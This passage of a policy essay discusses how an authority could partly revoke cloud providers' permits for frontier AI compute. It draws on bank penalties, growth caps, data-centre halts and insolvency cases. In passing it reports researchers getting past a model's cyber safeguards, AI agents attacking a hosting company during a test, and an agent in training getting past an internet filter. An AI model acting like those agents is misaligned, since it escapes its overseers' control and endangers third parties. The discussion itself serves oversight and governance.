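Partial revocation is harder to apply to pools of accelerators that several customers share. A provider might use the same chips to answer a hospital's questions by day and to train a developer's model at night. It would have to either move the hospital's work elsewhere before closing the pool or use software to limit the developer's share. An inspector would find a software limit harder to verify than a closure.

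A permit law could avoid much of this by requiring every frontier-scale cluster to have its own accounts, access list and chip records before the first customer uses it. Britain has required its largest banks to keep everyday banking separate from most investment banking since 2019, and the banks needed years to reorganise. Separating a new cluster before it opens should be much cheaper, and it would stop a provider from mixing its services as a defence against revocation.

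### BNP Paribas loses part of its dollar business

In the 2014 case in which BNP Paribas pleaded guilty, New York's banking regulator proposed a temporary ban on part of the bank's dollar business as one condition for not revoking its state licence, according to IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Faces One Year Ban on US Dollar Clearing*. Sources described the ban as the first of its kind for a global bank.

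The ban covered dollar clearing, the service of passing dollar payments between banks. For one year from 1 January 2015, BNP Paribas could not clear dollars through its New York branch and other affiliates for the business lines at the centre of the misconduct, as the US Department of Justice explains. The bank said these were mainly oil, gas and commodity finance in certain locations. It also had to stop clearing dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London for two years, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*.

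The authorities announced the settlement on 30 June 2014, which gave customers six months' warning. According to FOW's *BNP ban casts doubt over US clearing franchise*, BNP planned to send the affected payments through another bank and promised a smooth transition with no material impact on clients. Banker & Tradesman reported at the time that clients might leave in large numbers, though the rating agency Fitch expected no lasting damage. BNP is still one of the largest banks in Europe.

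The regulator restricted only the part of the bank that had misbehaved, as a cloud authority would want to do. But BNP's clients could carry on much as before because another bank handled their payments. That was fine for a legitimate oil trader, but if an unlicensed developer could likewise move its training run to another cloud, the penalty would hurt the provider without reducing the danger. The authority would have to tell every other provider to refuse that developer, while letting licensed developers move.

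### Growth caps on banks, and on a faster-growing business

A growth cap is milder than BNP's ban because it takes nothing away from existing customers. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, from growing beyond its end-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The cap lasted until June 2025, but the Federal Reserve loosened it in April 2020 so that the bank could make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. This shows that an authority can protect third parties without giving up the penalty.

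TD Bank has been under an asset cap since its guilty plea in 2024. Its two American banks together may hold no more than about $434 billion in assets, and the Comptroller can make them shrink by up to 7% if they miss deadlines for required fixes. The cap appears to still be in force, but BNN Bloomberg reports that TD plans to open 100 new American branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve. A limit on assets does not directly limit branches, and TD made room for new lending by shedding less profitable assets.

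A cloud provider would look for similar ways to grow under the cap. If the cap counted chips, the provider could add a lot of computing power by replacing old accelerators with faster ones. The authority should instead count total computing speed, including any capacity that the provider rents from other companies.

A cap would hurt a cloud provider much faster than it hurts a bank. If a provider with 26% of the market did not grow for a year while the whole market grew by 55%, as it did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, its share would fall to about 17%. In a market growing by 5% a year, the same fall would take about nine years. The provider could recover some of the lost revenue by raising its prices, because computing is scarce, but it could not win back developers who had built their next models elsewhere.

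A growth cap is a serious penalty that an authority might realistically use. The cap should cover only accelerators, so that a hospital can still add storage. Its main weakness is that it would not stop an unlicensed training run already under way.

### Google's halted building sites

Officials can also stop growth by halting construction. In November 2026, Google had to stop work at two data-centre sites within a week, according to *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week* (Lutz, 2026).

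Google won a permit in 2024 for three air-cooled data centres in Farciennes, Belgium. It later applied to merge two of them into a larger building cooled with river water. The regional planning minister overturned the amended permit in August 2026, citing the demand for water and the risk of drought. Google appealed and kept building. Greenpeace filed a complaint backed by satellite images, and on 26 November inspectors ordered about 300 workers to stop. Google maintains that its original permit is still valid, and a court will hear the case in the new year.

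In the Virginia case, a judge ordered Google on 23 November to stop building in Botetourt County because of the county government's behaviour, not Google's. Officials had added Google's agreement to their agenda in the middle of a meeting and approved it without discussion. The judge voided what the county had done since then and ordered a new public hearing.

Both orders affected future capacity, so existing customers kept their services, and neither order concerned AI safety. The Belgian case is still a useful warning about enforcement, because Google kept building for about three months after it lost the amended permit and stopped only after an outside group complained. Greenpeace could monitor the site with satellite images, but these could not have shown a training run inside a finished data centre. A cloud authority would need its own inspectors and a continuously updated record of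 large clusters.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest AI case involved a developer, Anthropic, and lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

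Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

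Access to Fable ended quickly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message told him to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The company's other models also remained available.

Customers objected almost at once. That Sunday, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They complained that the ban had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies with Fable built into their own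 software also faced interruptions, even if all their staff were American.

The two sides, each with an obvious interest in its own version, disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

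The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. He listed them in an annex to his letter, which also covered their foreign employees but did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

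Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. The Decoder reports that customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer, and that Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

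A company can evidently withdraw a frontier service within hours. The US government wanted to exclude only foreigners from Anthropic's top models, but Americans lost access too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that a rule about nationality was impractical on a cloud service that many customers share. A permit authority would do better to define the scope of a partial revocation by the chip-hours in providers' billing records.

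Lutnick's annex was far more precise than the original order, but under it officials decided which organisations could have the model. OpenAI had limited the release of its own latest model at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as CNA reports. A published threshold would give officials less room for favouritism than a list of names.

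It is unclear why the government reversed itself so quickly. The executives complained and the new classifier arrived within the same two weeks, so either may have prompted the reversal. Officials may also have decided that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The government could at least point to the new classifier as a repair, whereas in the ZTE case the president stepped in to save a company.

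The case probably makes withdrawal look easier than it would be for a cloud provider. Fable had been public for only three days, so few customers had come to depend on it, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. No cloud provider lost permission to sell anything. If a large provider lost its frontier permit, several developers might have to stop training at once.

Encouragingly, Amazon's researchers found the weakness and the government learned of it despite the company's close ties to Anthropic, so the collusion that Heim and colleagues fear did not happen in this case.

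### When people come to depend on frontier AI

Limiting revocation to frontier-scale services protects the public only if the public can manage without those services. OpenAI cites 1.2 billion weekly users, and some of them presumably need its models to do their jobs. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. If hospitals come to rely on frontier models as heavily as on ordinary hosting, withdrawing those models could do nearly as much harm as full revocation, and the authority would be nearly as reluctant to do it.

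The authority could ban new training but let finished models keep running. Waiting another year for a better model would be much easier for a hospital than losing the one it already uses.

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In its September post *Path to Astra*, it added that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. ChatGPT apparently stayed available throughout.

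The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models. The pause also covered testing those models and running them with tools, such as a web browser.

OpenAI made these pauses voluntarily and chose what to stop and when to restart. They show that a large developer can separate training from its products, but a company forced to pause might cooperate much less. The September pause also had to go beyond training, because an agent that can act on the internet may be dangerous whenever it runs.

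For the same reason, a ban on training would do little good if the problem were a model that had already been trained. The authority would then have to restrict the model itself, as the government did with Fable, and accept the harm to the model's users.

A complete ban on training would also prevent repairs. Anthropic had to train its new classifier to fix the weakness in Fable, and other repairs may require further training of the main model. If the rule added this training to the model's original total, it would forbid even a small repair to any model already above 10²⁶ operations. The authority could allow each existing model another 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the limit. About 1,000 H100s could perform these in 34 days, but they would be far too few to train a new frontier model from scratch.

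### A staged order

An authority could combine these limits in one order that becomes stricter over time. In a hypothetical example, the authority proves on 1 March that a provider knowingly rented a cluster to an unlicensed developer, whose training run is still going.

| Date | What the provider must do | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Pause the unlicensed run and preserve its files and records | Everything else |
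| 15 March | Stop new or renewed rentals of clusters above 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second | Existing rentals, including licensed training |
| 1 June | Stop all training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and use clusters above the March limit only to serve existing models | Existing models, repairs up to 10²⁴ operations each, smaller training runs and ordinary hosting |
| 1 September | If it has failed its first review, stop adding accelerator capacity | The same services as in June, with room for ordinary hosting to grow |
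| 1 March, a year later | Resume frontier-scale services, unless the authority renews the ban and publishes its reasons | All services, if the authority does not renew |

The first step needs to take effect within hours, and a judge needs to review it within a week or so. If the judge decides the authority was wrong, the developer can restart from its last saved copy and loses only a few days.

The gap between March and June gives licensed developers, who have done nothing wrong, time to finish their training runs. A 90-day run that started on 1 March would finish on 30 May. A developer with a longer run could apply for extra time or move to another provider, though it might struggle to find enough chips. These developers would suffer most of the remaining third-party harm, and the authority should count them before issuing the order.

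To get its permit back, the provider would have to account for how its chips were used. The authority could permit no more than 20 million unexplained chip-hours per 90-day period, about a quarter of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs, and adjust the number for faster chips. A fixed allowance is safer than a percentage because, for a provider with a million H100s, even 2% of the chip-hours in that period is about 43 million, more than half of what such a run needs.

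The provider would also have to refuse unlicensed customers in practice. The authority's inspectors could test this by secretly applying for large clusters 14 times. A provider that still accepted one unlicensed customer in five would have about a 4% chance of refusing all 14 applications. Finally, the provider would have to surrender what it had earned from the unlicensed run.

The first review would cover June to August. A provider that passed could renew its existing large rentals in September and would avoid the growth cap. If it passed again for September to November, it could sell all its frontier-scale services from 1 December, nine months after the order began. For the next two years the authority would keep the June restrictions suspended, much as BIS did with its ban on ZTE, and could reimpose them at short notice if the provider failed another test.

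If nine months without new frontier business cost the provider $15 billion, rather than the $40 billion assumed earlier for partial revocation, the required probability of carry-through would rise from 7.5% to 20%. An authority could plausibly reach 20% with an order like this, but probably only if it had used one before.

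## Keeping customers' services running after a withdrawal

An authority can reduce the harm a revocation does to customers by making it easier for them to leave the provider. It can also keep the provider's machines running under someone else's control, so that customers such as hospitals keep their records even though the company loses its business.

### How long it takes to leave

Getting software to work on a new system usually takes much longer than copying the data. A petabyte, which is a million gigabytes, takes about nine days to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

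Customers moving to another cloud face limited compatibility, staff who have to learn a new system, and poor information about what the move requires, as Tyagi explains in *Cloud sovereignty and contestability* (2026). Containers, which are standard packages for software, make some programs easier to move. But a program built around DynamoDB, which only AWS sells, has to be partly rewritten before it can run on Azure.

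A small company that sold software to the National Health Service (NHS) looked into leaving UKCloud, a British host for public bodies, in the months before UKCloud failed. It decided to allow three months for the move (Trendall, 2022, *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services as UKCloud customers hit*). The Pentagon needed more than twice as long to replace Claude.

A rushed or badly tested move can be expensive. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records from the systems of Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble using their accounts. TSB put the cost for that year at £330 million, and its service did not return to normal until December.

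A wind-down licence, like the one for Huawei's existing users, would give a cloud provider's customers time to move. For each customer, the harm is roughly:

daily loss × (days needed to move − days of continued service)

A customer who moves before the licence ends suffers no harm. Suppose 60% of customers need 30 days to move, 30% need 120 days and 10% need 300 days.

| Days needed to move | Share of customers | Days without service: no licence | 90-day licence | 270-day licence |
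|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 30% | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| 300 | 10% | 300 | 210 | 30 |
| Average | | 84 | 30 | 3 |

In the earlier invented example, full revocation would cause $150 billion of harm, so the provider could be sure the authority would never revoke. If all that harm came from lost service and fell in proportion to the average in the table, a 90-day licence would cut the harm to about $54 billion and raise the chance of revocation from zero to 46%. With a 270-day licence, the harm would be about $5 billion and the chance about 95%.

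These numbers are too optimistic, because the slowest customers are likely to include hospitals and ministries, whose daily losses are high. Some customers will also put off moving if they expect an extension, as Huawei's users repeatedly got. Still, a longer licence is a very small burden on the authority compared with the harm it prevents.

### European rules on switching

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. A contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the provider has 30 days to complete the move. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs. The old provider must keep the service running throughout and keep the data available for at least 30 days afterward.

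The slowest case therefore takes about ten months, not counting any extension the customer requests. A 90-day wind-down licence would expire while some European customers were still using their ordinary contractual rights.

Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, but only what it costs them. From that date, they may not charge for switching. They may still charge a customer that uses two clouds side by side for moving data between them, but only at cost.

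The Act does not require a provider to hand over trade secrets or develop new technology to help a customer leave, and it places most of the duties on the old provider. The new provider must cooperate in good faith, but the switching rules do not require it to accept a customer or keep spare machines.

Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that it is also unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only take its data away. It describes a draft amendment that would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving early. A permit law should cancel these penalties when the provider has lost its permit, since the customer is not at fault.

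Financial regulators also require plans for leaving a provider. Under DORA, a bank that relies on an outside technology company for a critical or important function must write an exit plan, test it and identify an alternative. In Britain, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle must themselves have plans to help financial firms end their contracts and recover their data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Neither set of rules covers hospitals, which could use the same protection.

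### When everyone leaves at once

Most exit plans assume that one customer leaves while the others stay. If all customers left at once, machines would be in short supply, and so would other resources.

Moving a complicated system takes specialists. Suppose 20,000 organisations each need 12 months of one engineer's work. An organisation that hires four engineers can move in three months. But if only 10,000 suitable engineers are available for all 20,000 organisations, the whole job takes:

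20,000 × 12 ÷ 10,000 = 24 months

Large companies would outbid hospitals for the engineers needed to move to another provider, so the customers the authority most wanted to protect would probably be the last to leave. The authority could give hospitals priority by paying for a reserve of engineers or by letting other customers' licences run for longer.

The departures also raise the old provider's costs per customer. A data centre needs cooling, security and engineers whether it is full or half empty. If half the customers leave and the costs stay the same, the rest have to pay twice as much, which gives them a reason to leave too. A buyer for the provider may then lose interest, since it would be paying for customers who were about to leave. Computing's *Customers rush for the exit as 2e2 nears collapse* raised this worry about a British computing firm in 2013.

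### How regulators prepare for a bank's failure

Since the 2008 financial crisis, large banks have had to prepare resolution plans, nicknamed "living wills", for how the authorities could close or sell a failing bank while its essential services continued. British banks must also arrange for the computer systems behind those services to keep working if part of the group fails. Some have moved shared systems and staff into a separate company for this purpose.

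Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, took over and moved the business into a temporary "bridge bank" it controlled. Depositors could use their money again on Monday and lost none of it. Seventeen days after the failure, another bank, First Citizens, owned most of the business. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, some of which it recovered from other banks.

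The bridge bank is a good model for a cloud provider because customers did not have to move before the owner lost control. But even with a standing insurance fund and decades of practice, the FDIC needed an emergency decision to protect deposits above the insured limit.

Officials may also decline to use a plan they have. The Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse when it collapsed that same month, but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by large public guarantees. Preparation gives officials another option, but it can't remove their fear of being the first to use such a plan on a very large company.

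### Bulb was too large to hand to a rival

Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 British energy suppliers failed as wholesale prices rose. The regulator, Ofgem, usually moved a failed supplier's customers to another company. For Bulb, which had 1.5 million customers, Ofgem instead obtained a court order on 24 November 2021 putting it into special administration, in which a temporary manager keeps a failed company running. A 2011 law had created this regime, but nobody had used it before, as the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2023) noted.

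Three administrators from Teneo, an advisory firm, ran Bulb for 13 months, with a duty to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) found that supplies continued and that service stayed at normal levels, so customers seem to have lost very little. Fees for Teneo and the other advisers came to £52.7 million.

The energy itself cost far more. The National Audit Office put total government funding at £3.02 billion, about £2,000 for each customer. It expected repayments by Octopus Energy, which took over the customers, to reduce this to about £0.24 billion. The UK government planned to recover the rest through energy bills and expected Octopus to repay its share by September 2024, or a year later under certain conditions.

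Bulb's sellers contacted 77 possible buyers, but only Octopus made a final bid. Officials transferred Bulb's licence, customers and some of its assets to a new company, which Octopus bought. A cloud authority could do the same with ordinary hosting contracts, but it might find even fewer buyers, and the only companies able to run the business might be the provider's largest rivals.

The government also made some of Bulb's business decisions because it was paying the bills. It told Teneo to buy most of the energy a day ahead rather than fix prices in advance, although Ofgem had advised fixing at least some of them. This saved an estimated £240.7 million, but it could easily have raised costs instead. A government funding a cloud provider might have to decide how much electricity or how many replacement chips to buy.

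### Two computing hosts that ran out of money

2e2, a British company that ran data centres and supplied IT staff, went into administration on 28 January 2013, according to IT Pro's *Memset comes to the rescue of stranded 2e2 datacentre customers*. The administrators, from FTI Consulting, could not sell it as a whole and dismissed 627 workers. They then asked customers for money to keep the data centres open. The largest customers had to pay £40,000 each, according to The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013).

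The administrators wanted a total of £960,000 by 5pm on Friday 8 February. They warned that without the money they would have to stop everything with no managed wind-down, as Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom* (2013) reports. They also said that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks.

Digital Health gives a slightly lower total of £940,000 and reports that the money was meant to cover only the ten days from 6 to 15 February. Customers had to pay or risk losing their service, and at that rate 16 weeks would have cost nearly £11 million.

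On the tenth day, an investor bought the two data centres and hired Daisy Group, a telecoms company, to manage them with 150 staff, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). Several hundred customers remained, but the largest managed services customer, an NHS trust, and the third largest, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, had already left.

UKCloud's customers got much more help from the government. A court put the company into liquidation on 25 October 2022 and appointed the Official Receiver, a public official who handles insolvencies, to run it. Two managers from the accounting firm Ernst & Young helped him. The Cabinet Office promised to cover his costs and any claims against him. Quin (2022), in *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*, told Parliament that an ordinary liquidation would not have protected public services in this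 way.

Customers also had to pay. About a week into November, they learned that prices had risen roughly sevenfold from the first of the month. A customer that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000. According to Trendall, prices rose because the liquidator could not legally run the company at a loss. UKCloud had been losing money before it failed, and most government departments had apparently left, leaving fewer customers to cover its costs.

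By 22 February 2023, less than four months after the liquidation began, all the customers had moved and the services had ended, according to *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*, an official notice to creditors. In May, Quin (2023) said in *Contingent Liabilities* that there had been "no unexpected disruptions" to public services. He was the responsible minister, and his wording allows for disruptions that were expected, but no serious failure seems to have become public.

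The Cabinet Office first thought it might have to spend up to £40 million after UKCloud collapsed. It provided £20 million and had recovered £2.5 million by April 2024, according to PublicTechnology's *UKCloud collapse has cost Cabinet Office £17.5m so far* (2024). The remaining £17.5 million equalled between five and six months of the revenue in UKCloud's last published accounts.

Early warnings probably helped UKCloud's customers. Britain's Security Industry Authority, which licenses security guards, had planned to move from UKCloud to Microsoft's Azure by June 2022 (SIA, 2023). UKCloud was also far smaller than the companies that could take its customers. If Azure lost its permit, its customers would have no provider that much larger to move to.

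### Running a hyperscale cloud without its owner

A different company can run a hyperscaler's software. In China, a local firm called 21Vianet operates Azure, and two other local firms operate AWS. Customers need separate accounts to use these clouds. However, Microsoft and Amazon set them up separately from the beginning and still supply the technology. Taking over a working cloud from an unwilling owner would be much harder.

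The simplest protection is to put frontier-scale services into a separate company before anyone breaks a rule. That company would have its own permit, chips and customer contracts, and the separate accounts that make partial revocation practical. If the authority withdrew the permit, it could close the company or appoint an administrator so that licensed developers could finish their work. A hospital's contract for other cloud services would be with another company in the group, which could keep operating.

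Full revocation would also require an administrator for ordinary hosting, who would need the provider's software and updates, its passwords and encryption keys, and the power to instruct its staff. Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees had to go to court just to read the bank's own records, so the permit should grant this access in advance.

Keeping the services running requires the provider's engineers as well as copies of its software. When Daisy took over 2e2's data centres, Daisy's chief executive, Matthew Riley, said "the staff are the key to this business". An administrator should be able to offer engineers large bonuses, paid by the provider, for staying until the customers have moved.

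Unlike 2e2 and UKCloud, a hyperscaler would be rich on the day it lost its permit. Suppose a provider has revenue of $100 billion a year, and this falls steadily to zero over the 12 months after revocation. It would still collect $50 billion in that time, but if its costs stayed at $6 billion a month, it would spend $72 billion, leaving a gap of $22 billion.

The authority could require a bank guarantee for that sum as a condition of the permit. At an annual fee of 1%, the guarantee would cost the provider $220 million a year. The administrator could then keep prices unchanged, and neither taxpayers nor hospitals would pay for the provider's violation.

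A long wind-down licence might seem to reward the provider, because it keeps earning money. In the Bulb sale, Octopus had to keep the new company separate and could not take dividends or management fees from it until the public money was repaid. A cloud administrator could likewise hold the profits during the wind-down and use them to help customers move.

The licence should forbid sales to new customers but allow existing ones to add storage, since a hospital will keep producing records. Hospitals could have a year to move and most other customers six months. Customers might have to show that they had copied their data and tested the new system to get an extension, so that nobody gained time by waiting.

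Everyone involved would need to practise for a withdrawal. A hospital could restore last night's records on another cloud and see whether doctors could use them by morning. The future administrator could try to run one of the provider's regions for a weekend without help from headquarters. The first rehearsal would probably go badly, but it could expose problems such as a missing password while there was still time to fix them.

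### Where these plans might fail

The separate hosting company may still depend on its parent's systems. If its customers log in through the parent's identity service, for example, closing the parent will lock them out. The hosting company could have its own copy of these systems, or the law could require the parent to keep supplying them during the wind-down. A copy is safer because it does not depend on the parent's cooperation.

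The parent company's engineers would be hard to replace. A cloud might run for weeks with a small staff, but someone has to find and fix security holes, and few people may understand the oldest parts of the system. If those engineers resigned in protest or took jobs with rivals, the administrator couldn't force them to come back. A short, well-funded wind-down would therefore work better than trying to run the provider indefinitely.

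Foreign ownership makes both difficulties worse. A British court can put a British subsidiary into administration, but it can't make engineers in Seattle write updates, and the American government might forbid them to help. In 2025 AWS announced a European cloud owned through German companies, with a copy of the source code for its staff in the EU. Microsoft promised to keep backup code in Switzerland for its European partners. These promises are encouraging, but they come from the companies themselves and haven't been tested against a hostile parent company or home government, and the copied code would go out of date.

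Duplicating everything would cost most customers more than it is worth. Suppose a hospital would pay $250,000 a year to keep a second cloud ready, and the yearly chance of a revocation is 0.5%. If revocation were the only danger, the second cloud would have to prevent a loss of at least $50 million to pay for itself. It would also protect the hospital if its main provider had an outage or went bankrupt, so a smaller loss could justify the expense. A sensible hospital might duplicate its patient records and emergency systems but keep only a spare copy of its old payroll files.

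Administration could also create a new danger, because it would give the government influence over some of the world's most powerful AI clusters. The control an administrator needs to keep a hospital online is probably enough to start a training run. The law should forbid the administrator from starting one, and should let the monitor count the administrator's chip-hours as it counted the provider's.

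### What has to be ready before a violation

| Measure | Needed in advance | Can wait until revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frontier company | Its own chips, contracts, staff and control software | Whether to close or sell it |
| Administration | Legal powers, a trained team, and rights to software, staff and keys | The formal appointment |
| Funding | A bank guarantee and a rule on prices | How to spend the money |
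| Wind-down licence | The power to issue one and a minimum length | Dates for each group of customers |
| Customers' exit plans | Copies of vital data and a tested way to use them | The full move |

The authority can draft a wind-down licence in an afternoon if it already has the power to issue one. Separating the companies would take months or years, and rehearsals are useless after a withdrawal. A provider is also far more likely to accept these conditions when it wants a permit than when it is about to lose one.
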